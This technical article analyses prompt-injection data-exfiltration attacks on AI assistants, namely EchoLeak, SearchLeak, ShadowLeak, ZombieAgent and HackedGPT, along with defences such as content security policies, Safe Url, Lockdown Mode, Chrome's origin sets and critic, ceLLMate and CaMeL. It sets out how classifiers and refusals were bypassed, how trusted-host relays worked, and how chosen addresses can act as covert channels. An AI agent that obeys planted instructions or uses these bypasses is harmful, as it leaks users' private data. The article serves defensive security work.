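Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's email, files and chats, has had two vulnerabilities in which a host on the permitted list passed data on. In both, the data left through an image, but the instruction to Copilot arrived as text in an email or a link, not in the image.

Images in Copilot's answers can leak data. The answer gives each image's web address, and the user's browser requests that address automatically when it displays the answer. The request sends any secret written into the address to the server, even if there is no image at that address.

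The first vulnerability became known as EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found it. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search brings up the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes the most sensitive detail it has into the address of an image. The employee never has to open the email or click anything.

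Microsoft had several controls in place. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of AI. A second control removed links and images from Copilot's answers if they pointed outside the organisation. It recognised the usual notation for them but missed another standard one.

The third control was a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends with its pages and the browser enforces. The rules can list the hosts from which a page may load images. Copilot's policy did not list the attacker's server, so the browser did not contact it.

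Ravia reproduces the list, which had 29 different entries, 11 of them wildcards. One wildcard covered every host under sharepoint.com, where Microsoft's customers, who can include attackers, have their own sites. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address on request, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams preview service, also on the list, fetched any address it received in the query without requiring an invitation.

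The browser enforced the policy correctly. It found the Teams host on the list and sent the request. Teams then sent a second request, containing the secret, from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's address. The policy did not apply to that request because no browser was involved. An ordinary redirect would have failed because browsers also check each redirected image request against the policy.

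According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and both published on 11 June. Microsoft stated that it had no evidence of real attacks and that customers did not need to do anything. According to Ravia, customers could have done little before the repair, since the researchers knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the theft.

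### SearchLeak: the same weakness a year later

In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) described its defences against injection in general, including warnings and markers in the prompt, detection tools, requests for the user's consent and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Blocking known methods is useful, but it does not cover a relay that nobody has reported yet.

*SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data-security company Varonis, describes such a relay. The attack began with a link to Microsoft's genuine site. The link contained text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot treated that text as instructions. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched her mailbox and wrote the title of an email into an image's address.

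Microsoft also had a control for this, which turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text. But it ran only after the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived. By the time the control ran, the browser had already requested the image.

The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying the picture's address, which Bing's servers then download from. Here the servers requested the attacker's address, which contained the email's title. A wildcard for bing.com had already been on the list that Ravia reproduced in 2025. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, but another host on the list could request an attacker's address as the Teams service had.

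Varonis showed the theft of an email title, which can be serious if the title contains a login code. It also warns that Copilot can read salary records and acquisition plans, but the researchers did not show that they had extracted any. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10. It records no exploitation and says Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem, but does not describe the fix.

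### Deciding what a host may do

Varonis advises security teams to treat any listed host that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data. The same caution applies to hosts that redirect visitors to any address or accept uploads from strangers, and to wildcards covering domains where anyone can rent a host. As with Zapier's server, an honest owner does not make a host safe to list, since Microsoft itself ran both Teams and Bing.

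Removing a relay from the list is the simplest remedy if the application can do without that host. If the application needs images from it, developers can sometimes narrow the entry. A content security policy can permit a single folder instead of a whole host, which would exclude a preview service at another path. However, the policy cannot restrict the query string, and browsers ignore the folder restriction after a redirect.

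Copying pictures to the application's own server keeps the user's browser from contacting an outside host, but it can still leak secrets. If the server fetches an address the model has just written, any secret in that address leaves with the request. The application has to decide whether the address is acceptable before anything fetches it. ChatGPT does this by checking the exact address, not just the host, against addresses already known to be public.

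A list can also be too broad for the task even if no host on it is a relay. The accounts assistant may need only one supplier's portal for an invoice, and a permanent list of every supplier gives an attacker more places to look for a weakness. Chrome's agent has narrower limits, which depend on the sites its current task needs.

Reddy and Gujral propose intervening earlier, by keeping email from outside the organisation separate from internal documents when Copilot assembles its context. If software had excluded external email entirely, the EchoLeak instruction would never have reached the model alongside the secrets. However, Copilot could then no longer answer a question that needs both, such as whether a supplier's latest offer matches the contract on file.

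## ChatGPT: fetching only addresses already known to be public

A web address can carry information as well as name a destination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example in which a user asks where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT has the information that she lives in London, so it offers a link to a car-search site with "London" at the end of the address. The site's operator learns where she lives when she opens the link, because her browser sends the full path to the server, which commonly logs it. An attacker can try to make the model put a password there instead. Most software accepts addresses thousands of characters long, so a single request could carry a page of the accounts firm's customer records.

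A model can leak data this way without a web-fetching tool. In EchoLeak it only wrote an image's address into its answer, and the employee's browser sent the request. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can leak data in a similar way, because they request the page behind a link posted in a chat to show its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this also happens when an AI agent posts the link, so private data in the address leaks before anyone clicks. OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through such apps, had this weakness in its default Telegram configuration, and turning off link previews removed it. A check on the agent's fetching tool would not have helped, because the messaging app made the request. The developer has to check the agent's reply before the app receives it.

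A preview can bring an attack in (a source), let data out (a sink), or do both. In some runs of the experiment by Lan and colleagues, the attacker's instruction was in the page's description, which is written for software and which a user may never see.

### From the first report to ShadowLeak

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI on 9 April 2023 that images in ChatGPT's answers could leak a conversation. According to the blog's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, OpenAI classed the report as "won't fix". Within days, Roman Samoilenko had published the same kind of attack, using a one-pixel image (Willison, 2023). Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft blocked in May with a content security policy.

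Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes OpenAI's first defence, a check named "url_safe" that appeared in December 2023. Before the web version of ChatGPT displayed an image, it sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified the address as safe or unsafe. Outsiders could only guess at the rule. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He could find no reason why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" did not. Because the web page had to request the check, every other ChatGPT app needed its own version, and the iPhone app did not yet have one.

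The check also allowed some domains where an outsider could read the request logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* used windows.net, where anyone can rent cloud storage from Microsoft and see the requests it receives. Rehberger had reported this gap in October 2024, and it was still open when he built the demonstration in 2025.

The security company Radware then found a tool that seemed to have no comparable restriction. Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading websites, and the user's email if she connects it, before writing a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which a stranger sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent. When she later asks Deep Research to go through her mailbox, the agent follows those instructions. It finds an employee's name and home address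 in another message, puts them in a URL and opens it. The request comes from OpenAI's servers rather than her browser, so her employer's firewall can't inspect it, and ChatGPT displays nothing unusual.

At first, the agent refused direct requests, and even after it began opening the attacker's address, it would not include raw personal details. Radware got past this by having the agent encode the details first, which the email presented as a security precaution. The software that carried out the request then received a string that looked harmless. Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI, which later quoted the email, puts the success rate at half. Radware used several variants, which may account for some of the difference.

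Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware (2025) announced it on 18 September.

### ZombieAgent and the rule against changing addresses

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them. ChatGPT could not add anything to an address, even when explicitly instructed to. ShadowLeak could not work under this rule because it required the agent to write the employee's details into the address.

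Within weeks, Radware had a way around the rule. Its *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which the attacker supplies a set of complete addresses, and the model conveys private text through its choice of which ones to open. ChatGPT opens each address exactly as the attacker wrote it, which the rule allowed because it restricted changes to addresses but not who could supply them.

Rehberger's 36 image addresses had relied on the same idea in 2023. *HackedGPT* (November 2025), from Tenable, another security company, used it too. Tenable found that url_safe always accepted links on bing.com, including those that redirect people from a search result to the site itself. Those links break if altered, so Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter and made ChatGPT display the matching links in order.

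Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and the bug-reporting service Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. Both Radware and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* date OpenAI's fix to 16 December, but neither describes what OpenAI changed.

### An index that has never seen a conversation

Six weeks after the fix, on 28 January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described the company's current design. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page across the web, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, other software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it without asking. Otherwise, the software either tells the model to try a different site or shows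 the user a warning and waits for her decision.

Suppose the poisoned invoice causes an assistant with this check to write a customer's bank details into an address. That address did not exist until the model wrote it, so the crawler cannot have found it on a public page, and the software does not load it automatically. This protection depends on the crawler collecting addresses independently of users' conversations. If the index also included addresses from conversations, an address containing a secret could enter it from one chat and load automatically in the next.

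Checking the whole address also stops leaks through relays on reputable hosts, such as the Teams service in EchoLeak, because no crawler would have recorded an address with the secret in its query.

There is an exception for addresses that the user supplies. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger understands that ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of that chat. This is reasonable for an address the user types. A developer who copies the rule for an application that reads pictures should limit it to typed text, because a stranger chose any address printed on the clerk's invoice.

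OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, it covers page visits and bookmarks, and in Deep Research it covers searches and page visits. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, in which the model can build and run small programs, use a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Rehberger's main practical worry is that some team at OpenAI will build a feature without the check. The iPhone and Mac apps once lacked url_safe, and ShadowLeak exploited a browsing tool that url_safe did not restrict.

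### The warning for unverified links

Many legitimate addresses are not in any public index. For example, a supplier's portal may create a separate address for each invoice, which a crawler would have no way to find. Some sites ask OpenAI not to index them, and ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. The warning says the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets the user copy or open it.

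OpenAI rejected a list of well-known sites partly because strict lists produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without thinking. Checking addresses against an index of the public web should produce fewer warnings. But a clerk who opens portal links all day would still see the warning mostly on genuine invoices, and would soon expect it to be a false alarm.

Reading the address carefully may not help her either. In ShadowLeak the stolen details were encoded, so the warning would have shown them as meaningless characters. The identifier in a genuine portal link often looks similar. When the assistant can finish the job without the page, refusing to fetch the address is safer than asking her about it.

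OpenAI says the safeguard is meant to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". The safeguard does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, and it does not stop attacks that need no web request, such as entering a false bank account in the ledger or emailing a stolen record.

The promise also allows a smaller leak. An attacker can publish a set of ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and then induce the model to choose among them, as in ZombieAgent. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. A large blog probably has 36 indexed addresses already, and Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands.

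### How much a choice of address can convey

The size of this leak has a simple upper limit. Let N be the number of permitted addresses that the attacker can tell apart when requests arrive. One choice among them conveys at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses that is about 5.2 bits, and with 4,096 it is 12. A series of k requests can take Nᵏ different forms, so the number of requests an attacker needs is at least

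bits in the secret / log₂ N

rounded up to a whole number. For secrets chosen at random, this gives:

| Secret | Bits | Requests with 36 addresses | Requests with 4,096 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 lower-case letters and digits | 82.7 | 16 | 7 |

These are minimums, and to reach them with 4,096 addresses, the model would have to match parts of the secret to addresses without error. The calculation also leaves out timing, which could convey a little more information if the attacker can control when the model makes each request.

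Safe Url therefore makes bulk theft impractical but does not rule out the theft of a short secret. Even with 4,096 addresses, stealing a one-megabyte file of customer records (eight million bits) would take about 670,000 requests, whereas stealing the password to the customer database might take seven.

Blocking some of the attacker's addresses has a limited effect, because the number of bits sent per request depends only on the logarithm of N. In 2023 url_safe blocked 27 of Rehberger's 36 addresses. The remaining nine could still convey 3.2 bits per request, so sending the 16-character secret would take 27 requests instead of 16.

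### Repeat visits and request limits

Rehberger proposes two further measures. The software could keep each page for a few minutes and reuse the copy, or it could forbid the agent to open the same address twice in a session. (Tenable noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT already answered from a stored copy when asked about a page it had opened before.) Under either measure the attacker's server receives at most one request for each address while the copy or the ban lasts. Rehberger also notes that when a browser loads several images, the requests may arrive out of order. For the 16-character secret, the minimum number of requests becomes:

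| Addresses | Repeats allowed | No repeats, order known | No repeats, order unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | 18 | impossible |
| 4,096 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

A ban on opening the same address twice is an obstacle only to an attacker who has few addresses and cannot recover the order of the characters. With 36 addresses, that attacker learns at most which ones the model opened, or 36 bits. More than 100 trillion possible secrets would remain. The ban barely affects an attacker with more addresses. Radware had already supplied separate addresses for each position in the text to preserve the order of the characters, and such a scheme never needs to open the same address twice within a block of text.

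Limiting the number of requests is more effective than limiting the number of addresses. Halving the requests halves the leak, while halving the addresses removes only one bit per request. With 4,096 addresses, three requests can carry at most 36 bits, which is too few for the 16-character secret but enough for a login code. Rehberger recommended in 2023 that OpenAI allow only one image, or a handful, in each answer.

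Such a limit suits images better than research, since Deep Research has to open many pages. How often the count resets also matters. ZombieAgent could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, so that the leak resumed whenever the user sent a message. A limit that resets with each answer or chat would only slow that attack. A daily limit for the whole account would slow it further, but a busy user might reach it by midday.

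### Who supplied the address

Another approach is to restrict where addresses may come from. The web_fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses that the user had entered, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the third source in July. Paul built a site whose pages offered Claude a choice of links, and the links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. OpenAI had fixed the same weakness, ZombieAgent, in ChatGPT seven months earlier.

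Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it fixed it by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages. An attacker might still try to get a set of pages into the search results, but would have much less control over which ones Claude receives. The restriction also makes ordinary research harder, because the next page worth reading is often linked from the one just fetched.

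### Browsing without live requests

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, and no live request leaves the company's network. The attacker's server therefore receives nothing from browsing, however many addresses the attacker has published and whichever ones the model chooses.

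Rehberger's short-lived copies offer much weaker protection, because the first visit to each page still reaches the server. In the stricter Lockdown Mode, search results may be out of date or missing, ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web, and Deep Research and agent mode do not work. A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and the mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

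Data could still leak through connected apps. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the mode does not automatically disable every app in workspaces run by an administrator. It advises administrators not to enable actions that write or change something, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that outsiders cannot see the result. For example, a tool that adds a comment to a shared document could publish a secret without ChatGPT fetching any address.

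Lockdown Mode still allows uploads, so the clerk could photograph the supplier's invoice and have ChatGPT read it, but she would have to open the supplier's portal herself. The extra line could still make ChatGPT answer wrongly about the invoice, because the setting doesn't stop the model from following instructions in a picture.

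## Chrome: limiting an agent to the sites its task needs

An agent built into a browser can click, type and submit forms on any site where the user has signed in, and checking an address before fetching it does not control these actions. Chrome has had such an agent since January 2026, called auto browse, which runs on Google's Gemini models. Google designed Chrome to limit the agent to the sites that the user's current task needs.

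### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

Browsers already separate websites through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so `https://shop.example` and `https://mail.example` are different origins. Because of this policy, a malicious page cannot read a user's balance from her bank's page open beside it. The policy also applies within a page. Advertisements often load in an iframe, a frame that shows one web page inside another, and a script in the frame cannot read the page around it.

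An agent can carry information across this boundary without a script, by reading one site and typing what it read into another. The browser treats both as the user's own actions. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a malicious page that contains a frame from a sensitive site, an instruction to include that frame in any summary, and a form that submits itself. If the user asks for a summary and the agent follows the instruction, the attacker receives the frame's contents. A malicious advertisement can also steal from the page around it. In these attacks, the sites stay separate only if the model resists the injection.

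Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Applying the policy literally would confine an agent to one origin, so it could not find a recipe on one site and buy the ingredients on another. Google's design instead gives each task its own small group of origins.

### Sorting origins for a shopping task

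Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls these groups Agent Origin Sets. An example from Google's launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, helps illustrate the design. A user planning a party finds a photograph she likes, and auto browse identifies the decorations in it, looks for similar ones and adds them to a cart, staying within her budget. Suppose the photograph is on a blog, one shop sells everything she needs, and she is also signed in to her email.

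The planner, which is the main Gemini model, reads the pages and proposes each action. When it proposes using an origin, a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gating function does not receive web content, so text on the blog cannot address it directly. Chrome keeps two sets for the session. The agent may read from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it may also click and type. For the party, the sets might look like this:

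| Origin | Agent can read | Agent can click and type |
|---|---|---|
| Blog with the photograph | yes | no |
| Shop | yes | yes |
| Advertising network, in a frame on the shop's page | no | no |
| User's email | no | no |

If the planner tries to visit an origin outside the readable set, a model checks the origin's relevance to the task before Chrome starts the navigation. The same check applies when a page itself tries to send the tab to a new origin. Chrome also has a fixed check, much like ChatGPT's, that any address written by the model is already public, since even a read-only site could receive data in an address.

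The sets limit where stolen data can go. If the agent can read r origins and can also write to w of them, it can carry data from one origin to a different one along

w × (r − 1)

routes. An unrestricted agent with access to 20 signed-in sites has 380 such routes. A task that uses the blog and two shops has four. Two of these start at the blog, which holds nothing private, and the other two run between the shops, where a malicious listing at one could try to obtain the user's home address from the other. With a single shop, only the route from the blog to the shop remains.

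These limits depend on the gating function choosing well. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the decision withstands malicious input. Even if the gating function never reads the attacker's page, the planner reads it and proposes the origins. An attacker can also choose a plausible domain name. In Google's example, the agent applies discount codes, so a site with "party-coupons" in its name could look relevant.

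### An advertisement with instructions in it

Suppose the shop's page shows an image advertisement containing an instruction to open the user's email and copy her recent messages into a product review. The advertisement comes from an advertising network and sits in its own frame. Under the full design, Chrome checks the frame's origin against the sets, does not find it, and leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model. The user still sees the advertisement, but the model receives none of its pixels, so the wording of the instruction makes no difference.

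This removes the source of the attack, which the accounts firm could not do. A shopping agent rarely needs advertisements, and the browser tracks which part of the page each frame occupies.

Now suppose the attacker sells decorations through the shop and uploads the same image as a product photograph. The shop serves the image as part of its own page, and its origin is on the list, so the model receives the image along with the genuine listings. The rule could exclude it only by also excluding the photographs the agent needs to compare. A sponsored listing that the shop inserts directly into its page would also get through, since the rule Parker describes applies to frames, not individual pictures.

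A single origin can contain content from many authors. A large marketplace may have a million sellers, and a user can trust the marketplace without trusting all of them. If a seller's image deceives the planner while the agent is shopping for party decorations, the agent still needs the gating function's approval to open the email site, which has no obvious connection with the task. But the agent can follow an instruction to choose the attacker's overpriced lamp without leaving the shop's origin. It can also follow an instruction to publish the user's delivery address in a review, if it can reach the account page that contains the address on the shop's site.

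### What the User Alignment Critic can judge

In Chrome's next layer, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Parker says this arrangement draws partly on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try again or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

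Some hijacked actions are easy to recognise from a short description. If the task is to buy party decorations and the agent tries to open an email account, the critic can reject the action as irrelevant without knowing that an image suggested it. The critic never receives the image, so it cannot be misled by a claim in the image that the user has authorised the visit.

The same isolation keeps the critic from checking facts on the page. Adding a lamp to the cart fits the task, so the critic could approve it even if the lamp doesn't resemble the one in the photograph. If a button marked "continue" also starts a subscription, the critic can object only if the metadata mentions it. The critic would also miss the false bank account on the invoice. A relevance check is weakest against malicious tasks that resemble the user's own, which agents in VPI-BENCH were also more likely to adopt.

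Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". The planner has read the page, and it chooses the action and any text to enter. If the metadata includes that text, an attacker who controls the planner can influence what the critic reads. Parker does not say which fields the metadata contains. Restricting it to a few, such as the type of action and the destination, would limit that influence but also give the critic less information for judging the action.

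### Which layers follow fixed rules

Google combines these controls with confirmations and with a classifier that scans every page for injections while the agent is active. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, Chrome's blocks actions based on content it has flagged. Most of Chrome's layers still depend on a model at some point:

| Layer | What decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new origin | Gating function, using a variant of the critic for navigation | Model-based |
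| Enforcing the origin sets | Comparison with the stored sets | Deterministic |
| Restricting addresses the model writes | Check for known public addresses | Deterministic |
| User Alignment Critic | Judgement of the action's metadata | Model-based |
| Injection scan | Classifier that reads the page | Model-based |
| Confirmation before sensitive sites | List that includes banking and medical sites | Deterministic |
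| Confirmation before purchases, payments and messages | Recognition that an action is consequential | Model-based |

Origin sets rely on both a fixed rule and a model's judgment. The rule compares each origin with the set, but a model chose which origins to admit. If the model admits an attacker's site by mistake, the rule treats that site the same as the shop.

The sensitive-site list has the opposite weakness, in that it may omit a sensitive site such as a small firm's payroll site. Persuasive text can't stop the browser from asking the user before it opens a listed bank's site. But the rule applies only when the agent opens a site and doesn't limit what the agent does there.

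Purchases are harder to cover with a fixed rule, because every shop builds its checkout differently and a click on "place order" is technically the same as a click on "show more". Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. That promise is weaker than the one for listed banks. An attacker might disguise the final button, or the classifier might fail to recognise an unfamiliar checkout. Chrome also asks before signing in with a saved password, and the model cannot read the password.

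### What Google has released, and an outside test

Parker acknowledges that the first version of the origin sets was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set. This version can restrict where the agent clicks and types, but it does not remove the advertising frame from the shop's page. Parker does not say how it treats the blog, which the agent only needs to read. If Chrome has to put the blog in the read-writable set, the agent gets more authority than the task needs.

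SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of auto browse on 28 January, as a preview for paying subscribers. Google Cloud has since announced it for eligible business users in the United States, and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* list an administrator policy called GeminiActOnWebSettings. In May, Google (2026) announced auto browse for Android and a plan to connect the desktop version to Gemini Spark, a personal agent that works around the clock. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala) reports that auto browse reached subscribers in India in October. The missing half of the design matters more as access widens, and an agent that works around the clock will often run unwatched. Neither the January nor the May announcement mentions the read-only set, so it remains unclear whether Chrome now withholds unrelated frames.

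Chrome appears not to have enforced this limit at launch. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in late January and early February 2026, using websites they built for the tests. When they asked Gemini in Chrome about a page, its answers included text from embedded frames, even frames from another origin. Gemini could also read what the user had typed into visible text boxes, but not into password fields. It read other tabs only with the user's permission.

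The researchers did not find an injection that worked on Chrome. Their simple attempts failed because the model refused to follow instructions on the page, and they did not try to develop sophisticated ones. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, they completed the theft in both directions between the frame and the page. They concluded that, apart from a working injection, Chrome met the conditions for such an attack. Because no injection succeeded on Chrome, the study does not show whether the read-writable set would have blocked the last step.

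A browser can withhold frames without judging their relevance. In the same tests, Microsoft Edge and Firefox gave their assistants no frame content, even from the page's own site. Firefox's request contained only the text of the outer page. But neither assistant could click or type, so neither had to handle tasks that require a payment form or calendar inside a frame.

Content can also cross between origins through chat history. Gemini in Chrome shared this history across tabs, so a false phone number from a fake bank site could reappear when the user later asked how to call her bank. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that this needs no injection, since the agent only has to retain the number without its source. Chrome's per-session origin sets would not obviously prevent it.

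### Permissions for other companies' agents

Google's origin sets protect people who use Gemini in Chrome. Other agents may control Chrome through WebDriver BiDi, a protocol for automated software testing that assumes complete trust between the browser and the program controlling it. In November 2026, Chromium engineers proposed a safer mode. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes "restricted sessions" in which an agent starts with only default permissions and must request any others. An access list specifies the origins it may visit, the commands it may send and the browser events it may receive. The browser could mark the tabs under an agent's control and let the user withdraw a permission or stop the agent.

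IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent look for products on a shop's site but not enter an outside payment site. The browser can enforce this limit by comparing origins. Google's proposal is at an early stage, and the company has not committed to including it in Chrome. Its designers acknowledge that if an agent is allowed to click on a site, the browser cannot distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes something.

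### ceLLMate: checking the request behind the click

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to close that gap with *ceLLMate*, a browser extension that checks what a click causes instead of the click itself. When a user places an order or deletes a project, the browser normally sends the website a request in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A button's position can change with screen size, but the request that places an order has a recognisable address and method. ceLLMate intercepts these requests and allows or refuses each one.

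To limit what an agent does on a site, the control must identify the action each request performs. A website or a trusted third party publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to actions such as "view cart" and "place order". Policies then allow an action, deny it or attach a condition. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's task and selects the narrowest suitable policies. The user can review and correct the selection, and the permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them. The model makes its selection before it processes any web page, so an image on a page cannot influence the selection.

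For the party decorations, a policy could permit one order of up to $50. With only a price limit, the agent could place two orders of $49. Amazon's order request does not contain the total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page beforehand. That total may be out of date if the agent changes the quantity and immediately orders, so ceLLMate slows down rapid actions until the page has updated.

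Chrome's origin sets cannot express a spending limit because they only distinguish reading from full interaction, a division that Meng and colleagues call coarse. When the researchers tested a simpler control that barred an agent from navigating directly to a site, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. ceLLMate addresses this problem by examining requests however they arise, and Chrome's design does so by checking new origins even when a page starts the navigation.

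Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on GitLab, a service for managing software projects, with two harmless tasks: commenting on a report and voting for it. Because injections had often failed against the models they tried, they wrote 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, as if the agent were already under the attacker's control. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is strong evidence that the extension refuses actions outside the policy, but the test covered only one website and included no attacks that used only allowed actions.

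Choosing the policy is less certain. Across 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three models selected the correct policies more than 94% of the time in every category. Some errors stopped the agent from finishing its task, and others gave it permissions it did not need. The models did worse when they also had to fill in details such as a spending limit. Of the 32 shopping tasks of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the policies and the details right on 26, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 31. The user is supposed to catch the remaining mistakes during review.

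The extension slowed browsing by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it. A user would hardly notice the delay, because an agent usually spends longer waiting for its model. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

ceLLMate does not hide malicious images. The sample policy for Amazon even permits requests to Amazon's advertising domain, so an advertisement could still tell the agent to buy a particular lamp. If the lamp costs $49 and the user has authorised one order of up to $50, the purchase goes through. Similarly, an agent with permission to comment on GitLab could put a secret in the comment. Meng and colleagues accept that ceLLMate cannot prevent the misuse of permitted actions. It also does not check traffic over WebSockets, a continuous connection that many sites use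 for live updates.

The extension depends on no other extension interfering with its requests, a condition that an employer can enforce more easily than a home user can. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in January, that let an extension with few privileges take over Chrome's Gemini panel. An attacker who controlled the panel would not need to deceive the model with an image.

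The larger obstacle is that someone has to write and maintain a sitemap for each site. Meng and colleagues built the one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions, and argue that websites have good reasons to do this work to protect their users. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the approach burdens web developers and fails if the policies are wrong. Google is now asking developers to describe their sites in a different way, through its proposed WebMCP standard, in public trial from Chrome 149, which lets a site offer agents named functions in place of buttons. A browser could check a request to "place order" more easily than a click, but if it checks only the named functions, an agent that can still use the ordinary page could bypass the check.

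## CaMeL-NOVA: fixing the plan before the screen is seen

Chrome's planner reads a page, proposes an action and then reads the next page, so a malicious image can influence every later proposal. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, CaMeL-NOVA, that removes this influence. One model writes the whole plan from the user's request before any component has looked at the screen. A second model reads the screenshots but cannot change the plan, and ordinary software carries out the plan.

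This arrangement provides control-flow integrity, which guarantees that only actions written in a trusted plan can run, in the order and under the conditions the plan sets. It does not prevent data-flow attacks, which leave the permitted actions unchanged but alter the values those actions use or which branch of the plan runs.

### One model to plan and another to read

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads text that a stranger might have written. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted data under a name and gives the privileged model only the name.

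For the poisoned invoice, the controller might store the photograph as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests that the quarantined model read the total from `$VAR1`, and the controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then requests a ledger entry for `$VAR2` without receiving the number. If the printed line causes the quarantined model to answer "forward the customer records", those words go into `$VAR2`. They may corrupt the ledger entry, but they never reach a model that can send anything.

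Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model's answer may go to the privileged model if software can confirm that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice", "receipt" or "other". He called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets raw text through would undo the protection.

The pattern also had a gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes may get the model to return a different address, and the assistant then emails the document as the user asked, but to the wrong recipient.

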